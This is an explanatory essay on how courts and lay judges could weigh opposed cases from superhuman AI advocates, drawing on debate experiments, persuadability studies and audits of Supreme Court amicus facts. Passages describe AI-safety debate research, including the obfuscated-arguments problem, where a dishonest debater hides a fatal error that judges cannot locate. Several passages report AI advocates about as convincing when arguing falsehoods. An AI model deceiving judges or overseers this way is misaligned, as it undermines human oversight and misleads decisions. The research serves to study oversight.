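In all of these models, the tribunal can confirm that the evidence each party presents is real. Suppose the jury in the coin-flip model cannot tell a real flip from an invented one, and that inventing one takes less effort than finding one. Inventing a head takes as much effort as inventing a tail, whichever way the coin is biased. *H* and *T* would then be equal, and the jury would always arrive at 50 percent. The merits would have no effect, even though the advocates were perfectly matched.

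Parties also argue about what undisputed evidence means. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models courts that must choose between two parties' explanations of the same evidence and cannot perfectly judge which one fits it better. A more extreme explanation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. The paper finds that decisions are biased in favour of the party whose explanation is more extreme and less likely.

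For example, suppose the evidence in the pollution suit suggests damage of $2 million. The factory's expert presents a model that puts it at $1 million, and the residents' expert presents one that puts it at $6 million. Even if the court chooses the factory's model 70 percent of the time, the average award is $2.5 million. Froeb and colleagues find that in this kind of dispute, the bias disappears as the court gets better at telling which explanation fits the evidence, or as the amount of evidence grows.

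Checking also mattered when the judges were AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether weaker AI systems could tell if a stronger one had solved a programming or logic problem correctly. Adding an AI critic improved the decisions in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that an opponent helps little if nobody checks its claims.

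### Flaws that nobody can locate

A tribunal may be able to check any single step of an argument but not have time to check them all. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in tests of debate, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. The tests, which used human debaters, revealed the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can often make an argument that contains a fatal error but gives almost no clue to where it is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to point to the mistake.

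Suppose the northern factory's AI advocate argues in 100 plausible steps that the solvent came from the south. One step is false, and the conclusion depends on it. The residents' hydrologist knows from long experience that the conclusion is wrong. If she could identify the false step, the judge would need to check only that one. Even if she could say only which half of the argument contained the error, then which half of that half, and so on, seven answers would be enough to find it.

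But she cannot narrow it down, so the judge has to check steps at random. If the judge begins by thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step, checking helps very slowly:

| Steps checked, with no error found | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 100% |

The hydrologist can say only that one of the hundred steps must be wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would hear much the same exchange in both cases. A general impression of the steps would not help the judge either, because hardly anyone can judge whether a claim is 99 or 99.9 percent certain. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being sound. If each has a 99.9 percent chance, that chance rises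 to 90 percent.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the kind used in encryption. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because there are none smaller than some number X and none larger. The honest debater can prove that factors exist, but cannot say which of the two claims is false without learning something about how large the factors are, which is extremely difficult. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain why an error in the dishonest argument would be so hard to find. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions because, as far as they could tell, someone could construct an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

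A judge could insist that the hydrologist explain her reasons in steps a layperson can check, but she may not be able to. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90 percent confident of a claim even when they could not write out an argument of that kind in a reasonable time, because their confidence comes partly from experience. AI systems may have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version a human could judge is too long for the system to produce. Researchers have since proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce the problem, but it is a theoretical design rather than a courtroom procedure.

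A court could refuse to rely on any argument too long for it to check, but it would then reject some sound arguments, such as a correct inference from millions of sensor readings. As a partial solution, Barnes and Christiano suggest that a long argument can still be trustworthy if it would take many errors to make it wrong. An argument that depends on every one of 100 steps fails if any step is wrong, but a conclusion supported separately by well readings, delivery records and soil samples can still hold if one of those sources is mistaken.

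### Assumptions that trials break

The models suggest that having evenly matched advocates and being able to check individual claims matter more than the tribunal's intelligence. The perfectly rational judge who heard only a prosecutor did no better than one who acquitted everyone, while the naive, biased jury reached the right answer after hearing two evenly matched sides. The main exception is disputes over what the evidence means, in which a court makes fewer mistakes if it is good at comparing explanations.

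Real trials rarely meet these conditions in full. Many claims, such as how loudly Herring spoke to Braxton, are impossible to verify. The parties often know different things, especially in criminal cases. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence, but the defence depends on them to recognise it. A party can also keep a consultant's unfavourable results secret, which the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could not do.

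The two sides seldom have equal money either, but having the court investigate would not necessarily be better. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) found that neither party-led nor court-led investigation is always superior, because the parties are better informed but the court is neutral.

When the advocates are superhuman, the most important omission from these models is persuasion. The modelled advocates affect the verdict only through the evidence and explanations they present, and most of the models give no advantage to the more skilful presenter. The models therefore cannot predict how far an AI system that moves opinions by 13 points in a short conversation would mislead a jury if an equally persuasive system argued against it. Finding out requires experiments, which researchers have begun to run with human judges and opposing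 AI debaters.

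## Weighing two opposed cases: what experiments show

Lay people judge better after hearing two AI systems argue for opposite answers than after hearing only one, but in the most recent experiment they still chose the wrong answer about four times in ten. The opposing advocates in these experiments were equally able. Researchers have also tested unequal advocates on legal questions, but with AI systems as the judges.

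### Two AI advocates before lay judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 human judgments from five online experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. For that topic, participants first said whether they thought humans had built aircraft that fly reliably faster than sound. Then they chose between two narrower statements. In one pair, the statements were that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and that it had paid for research into them and given up.

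Participants then read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. One side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other argued that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. Participants then chose again.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Another 80 people took part in a *consultancy*, in which an AI adviser argued for one assigned statement and nobody argued against it. The assigned statement was correct half the time, and participants could question the adviser. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

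An accuracy of 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. If 92 people answered by tossing a coin, there is about a 9 percent chance that 53 or more would be right. The improvement also looks larger because people started below 50 percent. If they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers wanted about half of the participants to begin with the false general belief, and randomly dropped some responses to get closer to that split.

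But the participants were not tossing coins, as the number who changed their minds in each direction makes clear:

| | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed advocates | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| One adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Two advocates moved people mostly towards the truth, while a lone adviser moved them about as easily in either direction. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, which is too far above 50 to be luck. If the true statement counts as the better case, it won 58.6 percent of the time and the false one 41.4 percent. The effect of the merits was therefore about 17 points, compared with 60 in the invented contract dispute at the start.

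People's initial beliefs strongly affected their answers. In the group of 92, those who began with the false general belief went from 20 to 44 percent correct, so most still chose the false statement. Those who began with the true belief went from 62 to 70 percent. An advocate whose case fits a common misconception therefore starts with an advantage that an equally good opponent may not overcome, and could try to keep people who share the misconception on the jury.

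Like most jurors, these participants were new to the task. But the test was otherwise unlike a trial, with about 600 words of argument, no witnesses and no consequences for anyone. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

### Feeling sure

Criminal courts need jurors who are right when they feel sure, because the standard of proof depends on it. Carro and colleagues found that more confident participants were more often correct after a debate, but those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher out of 100 were right only 75 percent of the time. A rating of 85 may not mean "85 percent likely", and a judge would tell real jurors not to convict if they had a reasonable doubt. Still, an error rate of one in four among the most confident people would be far too high for a criminal court.

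In one experiment, discussion made participants more confident but not more accurate. Groups of two to four people talked about the debate for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Jurors have hours or days and can go back over the evidence, so their discussions may improve accuracy more.

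Combining individual votes worked better than having people discuss the case. The researchers took participants who had read the same debate, sorted them afterward into 72 groups of three who never met, and counted their votes. A simple majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result in any of the human experiments.

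Much of the advantage of voting is arithmetic. If three people are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 65 percent of the time. But voting makes a group less accurate than its individual members when they are usually wrong, so twelve jurors are better than one only if most of them can recognize the weaker case. In groups where most members had started with the false belief, the weighted vote was right only 44 percent of the time, and adding more people like them would probably have lowered that figure.

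### Why earlier experiments had better results

Human judges did much better in two earlier experiments, in which they could check some of what the advocates told them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the advocates were mostly students from New York University's debate team, who argued over questions about science fiction stories, such as why a character had acted in a certain way. The advocates could read the whole story, but the judges had never read it and saw only the advocates' arguments and short quotations that the software confirmed were word for word. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI advocates.

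| Experiment | Advocates | Could judges verify quotations? | Correct with two opposed advocates | Correct with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 58% | 49% |

In three of the four rows, judges did about ten points better with a second advocate, though the gap in the last row could be chance. The exception is GPT-4, which was bad at defending wrong answers in 2023. When a lone GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when the adviser was human. An opponent adds little if judges can already tell that the adviser is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, was about as persuasive when it was wrong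 as when it was right.

The hidden story helped produce the high scores in two ways. First, the judges had not read the story, so they started with no opinion about it and had no misconception to overcome. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. Second, the answer was in the text, and the advocates could prove what the text said. An advocate who quoted a misleading line had to expect the opponent to quote the next one. On average, the human debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the story, which was usually enough for the judges to choose the right answer.

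Without verified quotations, the advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not find out. Khan and colleagues tested this with an AI system as the judge. The judge was less accurate when the advocates could not quote, and most accurate when they could only quote without arguing. The researchers limit their conclusions to settings where advocates can offer evidence that the judge can verify.

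Quotations explain at most part of the difference between the 88 percent and the 58 percent, because the judges in the earlier experiments were also more practised. Khan and colleagues trained theirs for weeks and kept 21 of the original 30. The judges in the 2023 experiment were often debaters themselves and learned after each debate whether they had been right. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many already had opinions. According to Carro and colleagues, debate improved human accuracy less in that study than in their own, though its participants were more accurate to begin with.

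Trials fall between these experiments. A lawyer can quote a contract, an email or a witness's earlier statement, and the judge can look it up, so a dispute that depends on such documents resembles the science fiction questions. But no document records whether a witness is lying, and a hydrologist cannot quote an inference from millions of sensor readings. When a dispute depends on matters like these, the tribunal's position is closer to that of the participants who read about supersonic aircraft.

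### How the better case loses

The most common cause of human judges' mistakes was a weak performance by the advocate with the right answer. Michael and colleagues reviewed about two dozen mistaken decisions in debates between humans. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 38 percent the judge missed a clear argument (some decisions had several causes). The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8 percent. In the debates that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the most common problem was also a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the advocate had chosen poor quotations.

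This puts a litigant with an ordinary lawyer at a disadvantage against a superhuman opponent, because the lawyer will miss more of the evidence that matters and the judge probably won't find it unaided. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, letting judges question the two advocates made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

Judges may do better if both sides improve together. Khan and colleagues had AI judges hear debates between matched advocates. The judges became more accurate as both advocates became more persuasive, because extra skill helped the advocate with the right answer more. When the judges heard from only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate. So two highly skilled advocates need not make both cases look equally good. But the advocates in that test were models from 2023, much weaker than the AI systems that have since beaten champion debaters,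 and their quotations were verified.

Another reason for caution about all the AI debates is that AI companies train their models to be honest, which may make them worse at defending a false answer than a true one. Some of the models Khan and colleagues used would concede when told to argue for the wrong side. Human lawyers seldom concede like this, and a company selling AI advocates would have a strong reason to build one that never did.

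### An AI assistant for the judge

A judge who cannot tell which side is right might ask a neutral AI system to read both arguments and give advice. Such an assistant would know far more than most people. On the questions about science and technology, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement about 85 percent of the time without reading any debate, while people were right less than 60 percent of the time after reading one. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90 percent and lowered Claude's to 79 percent, though Claude's decline could be due to chance.

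However, the models probably did well because these facts were in their training data, which would not include what happened outside the Staten Island home of Herring's victim. An assistant could therefore help a judge more with the background science than with the disputed events. The people who set up the assistant could also bias its answers. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from the false general belief, it was right only 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after.

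A strong advocate may sway an assistant too. Suttle and Lillis measured how much this happens in hard cases. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent experts had disagreed about the answer. Four AI models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Then 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner.

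The advocates were assigned to sides at random. If only the merits counted, each advocate would therefore win about half of its cases. *Persuadability* is the distance from half:

persuadability = (wins by one advocate − wins by the other) / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25, because its win rate is 25 percentage points above 50%.

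Every AI judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the advocates were most unequal, the stronger one won from 63 to more than 90 percent of the time, but only 66 to 79 percent when the judge was one of the largest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A court's choice of AI assistant would therefore matter a great deal.

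Some of this persuasion was probably legitimate, because better legal points seem to have helped. When GPT-4o argued against itself and only one copy had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, that copy won between 56 and 68 percent of the time. The number of arguments also mattered. Several versions of the Qwen model favoured the advocate who made more, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

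A model can score low on persuadability because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. This happened with GPT-5-nano, a small model, on its lowest reasoning setting. It had the lowest average score of all, but when Suttle and Lillis gave it the same two arguments in the opposite order, it changed its decision in 58 percent of trials. For the other models, reversing the order changed the winner in 11 to 38 percent of trials.

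A court could partly deal with this by submitting every case in both orders and ignoring the advice whenever the two answers differed. The judge should also be careful about arguing with the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 percent of trials when it saw one side's argument as part of a fresh question, but in 55 percent when the same argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. A judge who tested the assistant's advice by replying with the losing side's brief could easily reverse that advice, regardless of the brief's merit.

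Consulting several assistants might help if they are different models. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of mixed models from 58 to 64 percent, but did not help panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In those uniform panels, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one (26 percent versus 18 percent in panels of three). In mixed panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often. Human jurors may behave differently.

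In the last of the five human experiments, each participant discussed the debate with two AI systems before deciding, and accuracy rose only from 54 to 57 percent, which could be chance. But the researchers had assigned each system to one of the two statements, so the systems acted as two more advocates rather than as neutral assistants.

AI judges may also respond to different qualities in an argument than lawyers do. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments and say which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates and the AI judges all rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, hardly more than if they had guessed, so their ratings are a poor standard for evaluating other judges.

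A comparison with experienced judges deciding the same appeals would be more useful, but Suttle and Lillis leave that to future work. An assistant that lets the stronger advocate win 60 percent of the time would be an improvement if that advocate wins 70 percent of the time before human judges, but it would make judges easier to sway if the figure is already 55 percent.

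## Checking factual claims made to appeal courts

Appeal judges take some of their facts from written briefs, with no witness to question, and justices of the U.S. Supreme Court have repeated claims that turned out to be false or to have no source. They did so even though appeal judges have legal training, law clerks and months to reach a decision, which ought to make them harder to mislead than jurors.

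### How facts enter an appeal without a witness

*Adjudicative facts* concern the parties and events of one case, such as how many times Herring swung the knife. *Legislative facts* are general claims about the world that help a court decide what the law should be, such as how often eyewitnesses identify the wrong person. Despite the name, they need not come from a legislature. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis introduced the distinction in the 1940s.

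An appeal court normally takes adjudicative facts from the trial record, but it has much more freedom with legislative facts. Judges may get these from experts who testified at trial, the parties' briefs, their own reading, or *amicus briefs*, which are written arguments by people or groups who are not parties to the case. No judge screens amicus briefs for reliability the way a trial judge must screen expert evidence, and nobody cross-examines the people who wrote them.

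"Amicus" is short for *amicus curiae*, Latin for "friend of the court". The law professor Larsen explains in *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014) that the friend was once a lawyer who happened to be in the courtroom and had no stake in the result. Today it is usually an organisation that wants one side to win. Larsen later told a presidential commission that the Supreme Court received about one amicus brief per case in the 1950s and five in the 1990s. It received 147 in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case on same-sex marriage.

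### What the justices cited

Larsen looked up every citation of an amicus brief in Supreme Court opinions from 2008 to 2013, including dissents. There were 606, and 124 of them supported a legislative fact. Larsen then searched the other briefs in each case to see whether anyone had challenged the claim.

| Citations of amicus briefs for facts | Number | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in the opinion of the Court | 75 | 60% |
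| Named only the brief, not the evidence behind it | 76 | 61% |
| Supported a claim that a party had contested | 35 | 28% |
| Supported a claim that another amicus had contested | 33 | 27% |
| Helped answer a question that the justice had to resolve | 97 | 78% |

When a justice cites only an amicus brief for a fact, readers have to open the brief to look for the evidence, which may not be there. In a 2009 dissent, Chief Justice Roberts cited an amicus brief for examples of election spending that had hurt the candidates it was meant to help. The brief cited a law review article, which cited an email that only the article's author had.

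Other claims came from sources that someone may have produced for the lawsuit. In a 2013 copyright case, Justice Breyer wrote that American libraries held at least 200 million books published abroad. The American Library Association had used this figure in its brief, taking it from a blog post by an employee of a library cooperative. The employee began the post by saying that someone had recently asked the cooperative for an estimate, but did not say who. The figure may well be right, but at a trial a cross-examiner could have asked who wanted it and how the employee had worked it out.

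Some briefs presented a minority view without mentioning the majority view. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), Justice Kennedy wrote that severe depression can follow an abortion, though he acknowledged that he had found no reliable data on how many women regret having one. He cited a brief that relied on a researcher whose conclusions the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies rejected.

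Larsen picked these examples to illustrate the problem and did not check all 124 claims, so the study does not show how many were false. Larsen takes the low rate of challenges as a sign that opponents are not checking one another's facts, but the rate could also be low because justices avoid citing claims that a party has disputed. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to count the challenges to all factual claims in amicus briefs, including those that no justice cited.

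### The 88 percent of companies

The best-documented case concerns scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who objected to background checks that included questions about drug use. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Justice Alito wrote that "millions of private employers" used checks of this kind, and cited an amicus brief. Larsen noticed that the figure in the brief had no source. In 2017 reporters tried to find one, as ProPublica's *Supreme Court Errors Are Not Hard to Find* recounts. The number reached the opinion like this:

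1. The National Association of Professional Background Screeners, an industry group, used the figure of 88 percent in its lobbying material.
2. Nine months later, another organisation, the Society for Human Resource Management, surveyed its members about background checks. It found that 92 percent checked references and 74 percent checked for a criminal record. The figure of 88 percent did not appear in the results.
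3. The screeners' association joined a brief supporting NASA, which described its clients as among the "more than 88%" of American companies that check their employees. The brief gave no source.
4. Alito cited the brief in the Court's opinion.

When ProPublica asked for the source, the association first named the society's survey, then an early version of its results, and then two of its questions combined. None of these explanations held up, and the association finally admitted that it could not say where the number came from.

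The survey would not have supported Alito's sentence anyway. Nearly all the responses came from companies with at least 100 workers. Less than 2 percent of the roughly six million American companies with employees are that large, so there are fewer than 120,000 of them, far short of "millions". Alito's statement could still be true, because two million is only about a third of all companies with employees, but nobody had the data to know.

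The error probably did not change the result. ProPublica describes the claim as central to the ruling, but the justices also relied on the government's need for trustworthy workers and on a law that limits who can see the answers.

An opponent could miss the claim because the association made it while describing itself at the start of the brief, rather than in the argument, where a lawyer would look for something to rebut.

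### A claim that no opponent could check

The federal government's lawyers have also misinformed the Court. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man facing deportation asked to stay in the country during his appeal. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, wrote that officials had a policy of helping deported people return if they later won their cases. Chief Justice Roberts repeated this when he explained why deportation does not automatically cause irreparable harm.

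The statement surprised immigration lawyers, because some of their clients had won but could not get back to the United States. The lawyers sued for the records behind it, and the Solicitor General's office eventually conceded in a letter to the Court that no such uniform practice existed. Nken had won his appeal on another point despite the error. But by the time of the concession, lower courts had changed how they handled other people's requests to stay, according to a law professor whom Larsen quotes.

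Nken's lawyers had a strong incentive to challenge the claim and could reply to the government's brief, but they could not expose the error because the evidence was in the government's files. A more skilful lawyer, human or AI, would have had the same problem.

### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica also checked a random sample of 83 majority opinions from 2011 to 2015. The idea came from a mistake in 2002, when Justice Kennedy wrote that perhaps 80 percent of untreated sex offenders commit new sex crimes. The Takeaway's *When the Supreme Court Cites Fake News* (2017) traces the figure to a *Psychology Today* article. A co-author of that article has since admitted that the number was a guess.

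Only 24 of the 83 opinions contained legislative facts, and ProPublica found errors in seven of those. The reporters warn that the sample is too small to establish an error rate. Seven out of 24 is 29 percent, but the true share of such opinions with errors could plausibly be between 13 and 51 percent. They may also have missed some errors.

Some of the mistakes hardly mattered. In a same-sex marriage case, Kennedy wrote that most states let first cousins marry, when only 19 allowed it without restrictions. Anyone could have found the correct number online, and the ruling did not depend on the claim.

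Others concerned the argument itself. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court struck down most of a state immigration law but let Arizona keep requiring police to check the immigration status of people they arrested. Kennedy supported this part of the ruling with a report by the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for less immigration. According to the report, unauthorised immigrants made up 8.9 percent of the population of Arizona's largest county and committed 21.8 percent of its felonies.

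The second figure came from a study by the county's chief prosecutor, but in that study's tables the group's share of felony sentences was 18.7 percent. Even this was inflated, because the prosecutor brought unusually harsh charges against immigrants for smuggling, impersonation and forgery. Without those three offences, the group's share was 13.8 percent. That is about 1.6 times its share of the population, compared with the 2.4 times implied by the figures Kennedy quoted. He could still have called the share disproportionate, but his evidence for a serious threat would have been weaker.

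In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), which struck down part of the Voting Rights Act, Chief Justice Roberts relied on incorrect numbers from a Senate committee. His chart showed 64.2 percent of black voters registered in Georgia, compared with 63.5 percent of white voters. But the committee had counted Hispanic people as white, including many who could not register because they were not citizens. The correct white figure was 68 percent. ProPublica thinks Roberts's argument might have survived the correction, because the gap had still narrowed greatly since 1965.

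Corrections can take many years. In 2003 Chief Justice Rehnquist described the detention of certain immigrants as "brief" and wrote that those who appealed spent about four months in custody. In 2016 the government told the Court that the figures it had provided were wrong and that the true average was nearly 13 months. When ProPublica published its audit a year later, the opinion on the Court's website still contained the error.

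### Why opponents do not answer

Lawyers have good reasons not to answer a doubtful claim. They cannot know which of hundreds of claims a justice will use, and answering an obscure one may draw attention to it. They also have little room, because a reply brief in the Supreme Court is limited to 6,000 words. If 50 amicus briefs on the other side each made ten factual claims, a lawyer who used the whole reply to answer them would have 12 words for each.

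The number of briefs can also make agreement look broader than it is. *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) describes how specialist Supreme Court lawyers recruit the groups they want as amici and coordinate what those groups will argue. Twenty coordinated briefs may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

AI systems could make this worse by drafting more briefs, each with more claims, for groups that could not previously afford one. They could also help the opposing lawyer by reading all the briefs and listing the claims that have no source, but that lawyer would still have only 6,000 words to respond.

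### The case for amicus briefs

Without amicus briefs, judges might know less. Breyer said in 1998 that they help make judges "not experts but educated lay persons" on technical matters. Alito, then an appeal judge, wrote in 2002 that even a well-represented party may leave out background facts that an amicus can supply. One former Supreme Court clerk recalled often wanting more facts than the parties provided. The parties may have little reason to explain how a ruling would affect anyone else, such as a library with millions of foreign books.

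Defenders also point out that many cited facts do not decide the case. Some people think justices choose a result first and add facts as decoration. Larsen tried to exclude decorative citations and still classed 97 of the 124 as helping to answer a question the justice had to resolve. The strictest of three readers counted 75. A fact can still bear on a necessary question without changing the answer, as was probably true of the 88 percent figure.

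The risk of error is a reason to check amicus briefs more carefully, but not necessarily to ban them. A ban would not have prevented the mistake in *Shelby County*, and it might lead justices to do more of their own research, which neither side would see before the decision.

### Proposed remedies

Larsen proposes requiring an amicus to explain the methods behind its factual claims, use only publicly available data, and reveal whether it paid for a study it cites. These rules would have kept out the 88 percent figure. They would also burden small groups, and a study can be biased even when everyone knows who paid for it.

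Rule-makers have focused on who pays for amicus briefs. Amici in the federal appeals courts must already name outsiders who contributed money for a brief, but not their own members. An advisory committee wanted to extend this requirement to contributors who had been members for less than a year, because a funder could otherwise avoid disclosure by joining. The Heritage Foundation (2025) called the proposed changes a "constitutionally problematic solution to a nonexistent problem". In March 2026, Dever and Eid (2026) withdrew the package from the Supreme Court in a *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*.

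The committee then voted five to one to drop the requirement for new members. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026), that requirement might have discouraged groups from filing briefs at all. Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026) reports that the committee above this one approved the new version unanimously in June. On the usual timetable, the rule cannot take effect before December 2027. The disclosures would still concern who wrote and paid for a brief, so a trade association could comply fully while citing a number nobody can trace.

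Another of Larsen's proposals would let each party file a short extra letter, outside the word limit, challenging the other side's facts. This would add little burden and remove one reason parties stay silent, but it would not have helped Nken's lawyers, who could not see the government's files. Larsen also suggests that the Court announce in advance which factual questions interest it, so that better-qualified experts come forward.

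Fewer briefs would be easier to check. Larsen suggested letting each party approve only one or two factual briefs on its side, using a rule that required the parties' consent to amicus briefs. The Court has since abolished that requirement, in January 2023, according to the DRI Center for Law and Public Policy, a lawyers' group that favours amicus briefs.

Appeal judges could instead send a disputed factual question back to a trial court, where experts would testify and face cross-examination. Justice Scalia argued in a 2011 dissent that trial courts can find flaws in studies that the Supreme Court accepts "on faith". But a new hearing could add months or years to a case, and trial judges are not always good at judging science either. The answer might also depend on which side could afford the better expert, even though the ruling would apply to the whole country.

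Davis wanted the Supreme Court to have its own researchers, like those who work for Congress. The justices did not take up the idea. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg objects that a research service would make the justices appear to be writing laws instead of applying them. Researchers can also be wrong, so the parties would need to see their findings and have time to respond.

A research office could be useful without proving a claim false. Establishing that nobody could support the 88 percent figure took repeated questions to the association, but a clerk or an AI system could have seen at once that the brief gave no source for it. The Court could then have asked for a source before citing the figure.

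## Giving a verdict the losing side has reason to accept

Suppose the northern factory loses the pollution suit, and it really did leak the solvent. The verdict is correct, but whether the factory has grounds for complaint may depend on how the tribunal reached it:

- A *trusting jury* could not follow the groundwater model. It found for the residents because their hydrologist had identified the right source in 36 of 40 test spills.
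- A *copying judge* could not follow the model either, and signed an opinion that the residents' AI advocate had drafted.
- A *charmed jury* found for the residents because their advocate told the better story. It would have done the same if the southern factory had leaked the solvent.

Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about whether a court owes the parties only a correct result or also some understanding of why it is correct.

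### Must the tribunal understand?

In a 1998 article, the legal scholar Scott Brewer argued that parties have a right to *intellectual due process*, meaning that a court must not settle scientific questions arbitrarily. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon 2018) gives the example of a court that flips a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red or green. The court would be right about half the time, but its verdict would be illegitimate even when it was correct. Brewer thinks jurors do much the same when they choose between experts by an unreliable shortcut, such as a confident manner. Brewer concludes that if the experts are sincere and have similar credentials, a layperson will on average choose no better than a coin. Beecher-Monas extends the complaint to judges who screen expert evidence by convenient rules with little scientific basis.

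In the experiments with opposing AI advocates, participants who could not verify either side's claims still beat chance by about nine percentage points. This suggests that Brewer is slightly too pessimistic, but so small a margin would do little to reassure someone who lost a lawsuit.

Brewer proposes a decision-maker who wears "two hats", with both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon objects that no judge can be an expert in every science that comes up in court, and instead proposes an office of scientists within the federal judiciary who would decide some scientific questions before trial and testify about others. This could work for science that somebody understands, but not for a chain of inference that no human expert can follow.

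In 1993 Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether experts should educate jurors, who then decide for themselves, or whether jurors should defer to the experts. In *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence*, Allen (2013) describes most trials as educational events, in which the fact-finder should understand the evidence and reason from it. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recounts a difficulty that Learned Hand, later a well-known federal judge, raised in 1901, when he asked how jurors could choose between experts who were called because jurors lacked their experience.

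Educating jurors works when the lesson is short, as it was for the mock jurors in Delaware, but it may fail when they must follow an inference from millions of sensor readings. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes that courts ask what the relevant experts generally believe instead of having jurors decide the science. Deferring to experts is sensible for a question like whether a drug causes birth defects. It doesn't help with an argument that an AI advocate devised last week for a single case, because no experts have had time to form an opinion about it.

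### Is a correct result enough?

Some people think a trial succeeds if its outcome is accurate and fails if it isn't. The legal scholar Sarah Summers calls this the "received" view, according to Jackson (2023). Enoch, Fisher and Spectre defend a more careful version in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* They ask readers to imagine designing the legal system their children will live under, and to consider how many more false convictions they would allow so that fact-finders would *know* their findings were true instead of merely being right. Enoch and colleagues think the answer should be none. They say the same of all other purely intellectual merits a finding might have, which presumably include understanding.

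In an invented example, a jury that relies on a tested method gets 90 verdicts in 100 right, and a jury that insists on understanding the evidence gets 80 right. If only accuracy matters, the jury that relies on the method is better.

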